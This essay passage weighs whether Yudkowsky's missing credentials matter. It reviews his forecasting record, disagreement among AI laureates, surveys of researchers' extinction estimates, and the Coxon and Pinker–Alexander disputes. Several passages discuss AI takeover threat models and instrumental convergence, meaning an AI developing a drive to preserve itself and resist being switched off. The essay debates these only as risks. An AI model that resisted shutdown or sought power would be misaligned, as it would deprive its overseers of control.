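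In his essays on quantum mechanics, Yudkowsky defends the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event really happens, and calls it obvious. According to commenters under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson thought Yudkowsky got most of the technical material right but was too sure of his conclusion. One commenter, a former professional physicist, had reached all the same conclusions and thought Yudkowsky's confidence was justified. Another said that Yudkowsky mixes up two rival interpretations.

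A degree is supposed to indicate competence, and readers can examine Yudkowsky's directly in his publications and predictions. The specialists who read his work closely found real ability, some mistakes that a supervisor might have caught, and usually too much confidence.

### Garfinkel's list of bad predictions

Garfinkel makes the same complaint about confidence in the best-known review of Yudkowsky's forecasts. He wrote it in June 2022, after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel wanted people to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. He deliberately chose unfavourable cases, which he called "cherry-picked", and said that a fuller survey would surely look better. He also wrote that some people are too dismissive of Yudkowsky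 because they attach too much significance to his lack of traditional credentials.

The earliest case is about nanotechnology, here meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Until at least 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected it "no later than 2010" and thought somebody would almost certainly misuse it, probably causing extinction. His remedy was to build superintelligence first. Garfinkel understands that this was a large part of why the institute was founded, and it originally set out to build advanced AI.

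One defender compared citing this old prediction to digging up somebody's high-school essays. A MIRI employee added that Yudkowsky had written most of the text at seventeen, and that Eric Drexler, the leading authority on the subject, had been nearly as wrong about the date. Garfinkel replied that very few young people decide that a new technology is about to kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it. The prediction also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes now, so it deserves some weight, though less than a similar mistake made at forty would.

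Another commenter suggested ignoring failed predictions of extinction, since nobody would be alive to notice a successful one. Someone replied with a hypothetical in which your friend Eli is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. If you are still alive after ten minutes, the odds that Eli is right have fallen from 99:1 to 99:1,024, a probability of about 9%. After twelve hours, you should certainly not trust his warnings about other objects, such as the light fixture. The first commenter conceded the point.

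Garfinkel's second case is Yudkowsky's expectation in 2001 that his own small team would build an AI that would pass human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Defenders noted that he had said this was only a guess. But the MIRI employee, who defended him on most other points, called it "very dumb" to believe that the institute's first untested idea would work.

The third case is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky was nearly thirty at the time, and specialists still dispute who was right. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with a few deep insights writes a program that runs on modest hardware and improves itself until it overtakes the world. Hanson expected more gradual progress that would depend on computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel thinks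 Hanson's view has held up better, because modern AI needs enormous amounts of computing power and data.

Gwern draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which turned out to be a dead end. Modern AI uses short, general programs that took over one specialised field after another, and Gwern thinks this is much closer to what Yudkowsky described. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought Hanson was closer to right than Yudkowsky about how gradual and widespread progress would be, but said that Hanson's dates for advanced AI looked bad. Unlike the prediction of an eclipse, this one is still hard to check, and a novice who tries needs some of the expertise that the track record was supposed to make unnecessary.

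Garfinkel also accused Yudkowsky of never facing up to these failures. The MIRI employee pointed to a series of essays Yudkowsky had written about his early mistakes, including "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". Garfinkel had read them as explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about alignment, with little about why his forecasts had failed.

In a follow-up comment, Garfinkel wrote that he had not done enough to support his post's main claim about how much to trust Yudkowsky, and that he had not explained how he picked the examples. He had first meant to say that a dramatic, overconfident forecast guided every stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realised that he couldn't defend this. He still thinks the record suggests a strong bias towards such forecasts.

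### Predictions that came out better

Yudkowsky's defenders mostly cite one success, that he took the danger of advanced AI seriously when almost nobody else did. This was an achievement, as Garfinkel agrees, but another commenter pointed out two weaknesses in using it as evidence of good forecasting. First, many able people now share the worry, but the prediction has neither come true nor failed. Second, somebody inclined to see doom everywhere would also be early to find a real danger, so the success does little to rule out that bias.

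In 1999 Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic estimate for an AI that improves itself past human level, but no such AI had appeared by the end of that year. A commenter argued in 2023 that he was still far closer than his contemporaries, most of whom would have given such an AI almost no chance of arriving in the 2020s.

In late 2021, Yudkowsky gave AI more than a 16% chance of being able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave it about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky earns some credit for giving this result at least twice the probability Christiano did, although both thought it unlikely.

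Yudkowsky has made few forecasts of this kind, partly because he avoids them. He has called "naming particular years" a harmful habit of thought and says that his intuitions are better than any probabilities he could put on them. That may be true, but it leaves a novice with little to check. His central prediction is even less useful for judging his reliability, because by the time everybody could see that he was right, it would be too late to act on his warning.

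### What a poor record counts against

Even if we accept Garfinkel's selection of predictions, Yudkowsky's record is a reason to distrust his confidence more than his ideas. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident but still thought people should defer to him about which ideas to take seriously. Ngo wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", because most people with clean records have never made a big claim.

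Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, objected that the exact odds matter to anyone who has to make decisions now. Suppose a donor wants to prevent pandemics that could end humanity. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, that work makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. If the risk from AI is 50%, the work can make a lasting difference in half of all futures, so the donation is 5,000 times as valuable. A donor who takes the figure on trust should care a great deal whether the person who supplied it tends to exaggerate.

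A reader who has worked through Yudkowsky's argument has little need of his track record, or of a degree, to judge it. None of its five steps includes a date, and he could have been wrong about nanotechnology in 1999 and still be right that training gives an AI goals nobody chose. But a reader can use the failed predictions to decide which steps to check first. Garfinkel argues that the classic case for AI risk relied on a very sudden jump in ability, the same assumption behind the brain in the basement. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the danger is much the same whether the jump takes a week or a year, but agreed that the situation would look very different if AI spent five years or more at around human level.

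## What credentialed experts believe, and who counts as an expert

A reader who discounts Yudkowsky because he has no degree will presumably listen to people who have one. Many of those people do not reject the fear of superintelligence, so his lack of a degree is not enough reason to dismiss it.

### The split among the Turing laureates

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize. Hardly anyone has better credentials in the technology Yudkowsky is afraid of, and the three disagree about how dangerous it is.

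Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio said the same year that he saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

LeCun thinks such fears are wrong and "extremely destructive". In May 2026, he said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. He advised people to ignore the heads of AI companies, who have an interest in making their products sound powerful, and said that current systems are "still not very good at reasoning". LeCun also has a product to promote, since his own company, AMI Labs,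 is building systems meant to overcome that weakness.

LeCun argued more specifically on Twitter in 2023 that an AI would want to dominate people only if somebody designed it to, and that engineers obviously won't. This contradicts the fourth step of Yudkowsky's case, that an AI's makers cannot choose what it will want. If LeCun is right, the case fails regardless of who makes it.

LeCun also came closer to making the credential argument than any other critic of his standing. In 2023 he wrote that doing a PhD, getting research past an advisor and surviving peer review teach scientists not to fool themselves. One reader thought he might have meant this as one way to learn that, not the only way. But Hinton and Bengio had the same training and are worried about AI, so the training can't explain why LeCun thinks there is nothing to fear.

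### A real chance or a near-certainty

Hinton and Bengio agree with Yudkowsky that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is a different claim, and far fewer experts share it.

Published lists of p(doom) estimates are less exact than they look. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives it as about 50 percent. "Doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability.

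Some current and former employees of leading AI laboratories put the risk of extinction high. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimates it at 10 percent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years if governments don't regulate and companies don't agree to slow down.

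Yudkowsky is unusually pessimistic even among people who work on AI risk. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is one of the few credentialed experts as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

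A probability of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, and 99.5 percent is odds of 199 to 1. To move from the first to the second, someone would need evidence about 600 times as likely to turn up if doom is coming as if it isn't. Starting from 5 percent, they would need evidence nearly 3,800 times as likely. Anyone who defers to experts therefore has good reason to worry about extinction, but little reason to adopt Yudkowsky's number.

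### What surveys of researchers found

Laureates and laboratory staff who speak to journalists are a tiny and unusual sample of AI researchers. For several years the main evidence about other researchers' views was a 2023 survey of 2,778 people, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team contacted about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, offered payment, kept the invitation vague about the topic, and got answers from 15 percent.

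Each participant received one of three questions at random. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5 percent. The third version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The researchers' answers clearly depended on what the question brought to mind.

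In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Answers about dates depend even more on the wording. Respondents' median dates for machines that could do the work of most human professions and for the full automation of labour differed by more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

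A separate study from 2023 suggests that estimates of extinction risk may depend heavily on how the question is asked. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When researchers first showed people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times lower, or roughly 1 in 15 million. Grace replies that she knows of only one study with this result, and that she would expect somebody who means a tiny fraction of a percent to type 0 or 1, not 5.

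Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues instead in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. Grace's best reply is that respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent, so the result did not come from committed worriers.

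Grace's team repeated the survey in 2024. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) reports that over half of the 1,580 participants gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted safety research given higher priority. Most participants were academics with no company affiliation. Alexander cites this as evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. It also weakens LeCun's advice to ignore chief executives, since these academics are worried too.

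The largest recent survey seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed replies from 4,260 researchers contacted in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. On a separate question, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

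In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam contrasted these results with Yudkowsky's book and answered the title's question by saying that the survey "suggests not". She introduced Yudkowsky as a "prominent artificial intelligence researcher", a description that people who make the credential argument would reject.

The survey is good evidence that extinction is not most researchers' chief concern, but weak evidence about how likely they think it is. A researcher can worry most about misinformation and still think AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity. The survey also divides related worries among several categories. Alignment and control had 4.0 percent, advanced AI 2.0 percent and disempowerment 1.0 percent. Together with existential risk, they would total 10.4 percent if no answer fell into two of them, almost as much as malicious use.

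The two teams also disagree about the response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, counting all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire out of 99,516 invited. AI Impacts puts it at 4 percent, which matches the 4,260 replies in the final analysis. The 15 percent response rate for Grace's own survey counts everyone who answered any question, so the fair comparison is with 7.6 percent. In both surveys, most of the people invited did not take part.

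People who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. People who chose to attend a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent on nearly the same question Grace's team asked, about three times the researchers' mean.

Both big surveys also describe opinion in 2024 or earlier. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could favour this policy for reasons other than extinction, but the result does not fit the idea that the profession finds the whole worry silly.

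### What AI experts know about AI safety

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports on 111 people, mostly academics, who made up about 10 percent of the 1,090 he emailed. Roughly a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, many of them from the fellowship programme that supported his study.

He found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others see it as an agent that may become uncontrollable and will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group tended to think talk of catastrophe is overstated and wanted advanced AI sooner.

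Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, which is Yudkowsky's reason for expecting an AI to resist being switched off. Of the experts, 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it fairly well or better.) A third knew as little about the alignment problem, and 77 percent knew as little about "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

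The experts who knew these ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

Field's data support only a modest version of this claim. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. People may also have read about safety because they were already worried. Field gave participants short texts on AI, some of which were warnings, and their views barely changed, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test. Also, 51 percent of participants expected advanced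 AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, so many had come across the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

Still, the results count against a simple appeal to credentials. A degree in machine learning shows that someone understands how to train a model, not that they have ever considered Yudkowsky's argument. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than their colleagues about some of the standard machine learning concepts on Field's list.

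### Which expertise applies

The five steps in Yudkowsky's argument belong to different fields, and no university gives a degree that covers them all. Whether training gives an AI lasting wants is a question for people who build AI or study alignment. Whether a superintelligence would beat humanity is a question about computer security, biology and war. Cognitive scientists and philosophers study what intelligence is, and how soon any of this might happen is a matter of forecasting.

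People who build AI systems know them best, but this knowledge may make them less certain about the future. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that those closest to a technology see more of its uncertainties than people one step removed. They object to treating researchers as having privileged access to what will happen.

Alignment researchers have spent the most time studying the risk Yudkowsky describes. But people who think the danger is imaginary seldom make a career of preventing it, so the researchers' agreement that it is real is partly a result of who joins the field.

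Forecasters have methods for checking themselves, yet they disagree widely about AI risk. In one tournament, experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the risk that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Leaving out seven who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of the estimates ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. AI experts have trouble with nearer questions as well. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 percent. In 2026, only a few months after LeCun's remark about poor reasoning, an OpenAI model solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

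### The dispute over Jacob Coxon

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher with the kind of experience Yudkowsky lacks, resigned from Anthropic and gave a similar warning. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed that he and others there believed this, and he put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

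Some critics attacked Coxon's standing. One called him an entry-level employee, and others spread false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, rejected these attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He called the entry-level label absurd, since Coxon had already spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

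Marcus did not accept Coxon's conclusion, though. He thought Coxon could testify to what people inside the companies believe, but that some of his claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Marcus argued that being skilled at building AI doesn't give someone broad knowledge of how the world works, and that people who imagine a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about war. He considered Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt to explain how a superintelligence would kill everyone, but he found its explanation weak and unconvincing.

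Marcus divides the claim into parts and asks who is in a position to know each one, which is a much better way to use expertise than asking for a CV. By this method, Yudkowsky would get some credit on alignment but very little on military matters, where a doctorate in computer science would not help him. Security specialists made a similar division after Coxon's resignation. According to Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, they argued that the AI incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.

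The attacks on Coxon also fit Yudkowsky's suspicion that credentials would not satisfy the people who ask for them. The fit is loose because the people who belittled Coxon may not be the same people who complain about Yudkowsky's schooling.

### Pinker and Alexander

Neither Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, nor Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, trained as an AI researcher. In September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), where he accepted that AI has real dangers but suggested that "doomerism may be counterproductive". He apologised for any unintended offence and denied that his posts had been personal attacks. He said he had mainly contributed reasonable arguments, and he listed four.

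Alexander rejected this in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and wanted to read Pinker's own words back to him on a stage. But he at least separated the arguments from the personal criticism, promising to answer the arguments first and impugn Pinker's honour afterwards.

Pinker's first argument, which draws on his own field, is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that a more modest claim is enough for his argument. He says that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still,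 and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below the human level. He adds that the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and predicting political events, so their abilities seem to rise together.

Alexander also brought up Pinker's track record. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Later models could handle examples of this kind. This is a fair criticism of Pinker's forecasting, but it does not refute all of his argument, because a system can become far better at reasoning and still need experiments to learn how the world works.

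Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, and noted that the year Alexander and his co-authors had thought most likely was only six weeks away. In the passage Pinker quotes, however, the AI kills everyone in mid-2030. He also cited Alexander's estimates of a 20 to 33 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". If that description is fair to Alexander's estimates, it is equally fair to Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent and to the zero that some lists give for LeCun.

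Robbins points out that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and that neither wants a ban. They disagree about what kind of thing AI is. Pinker's training helps with the part of that question about minds in general, but neither man's degree covers what a future AI system will do.
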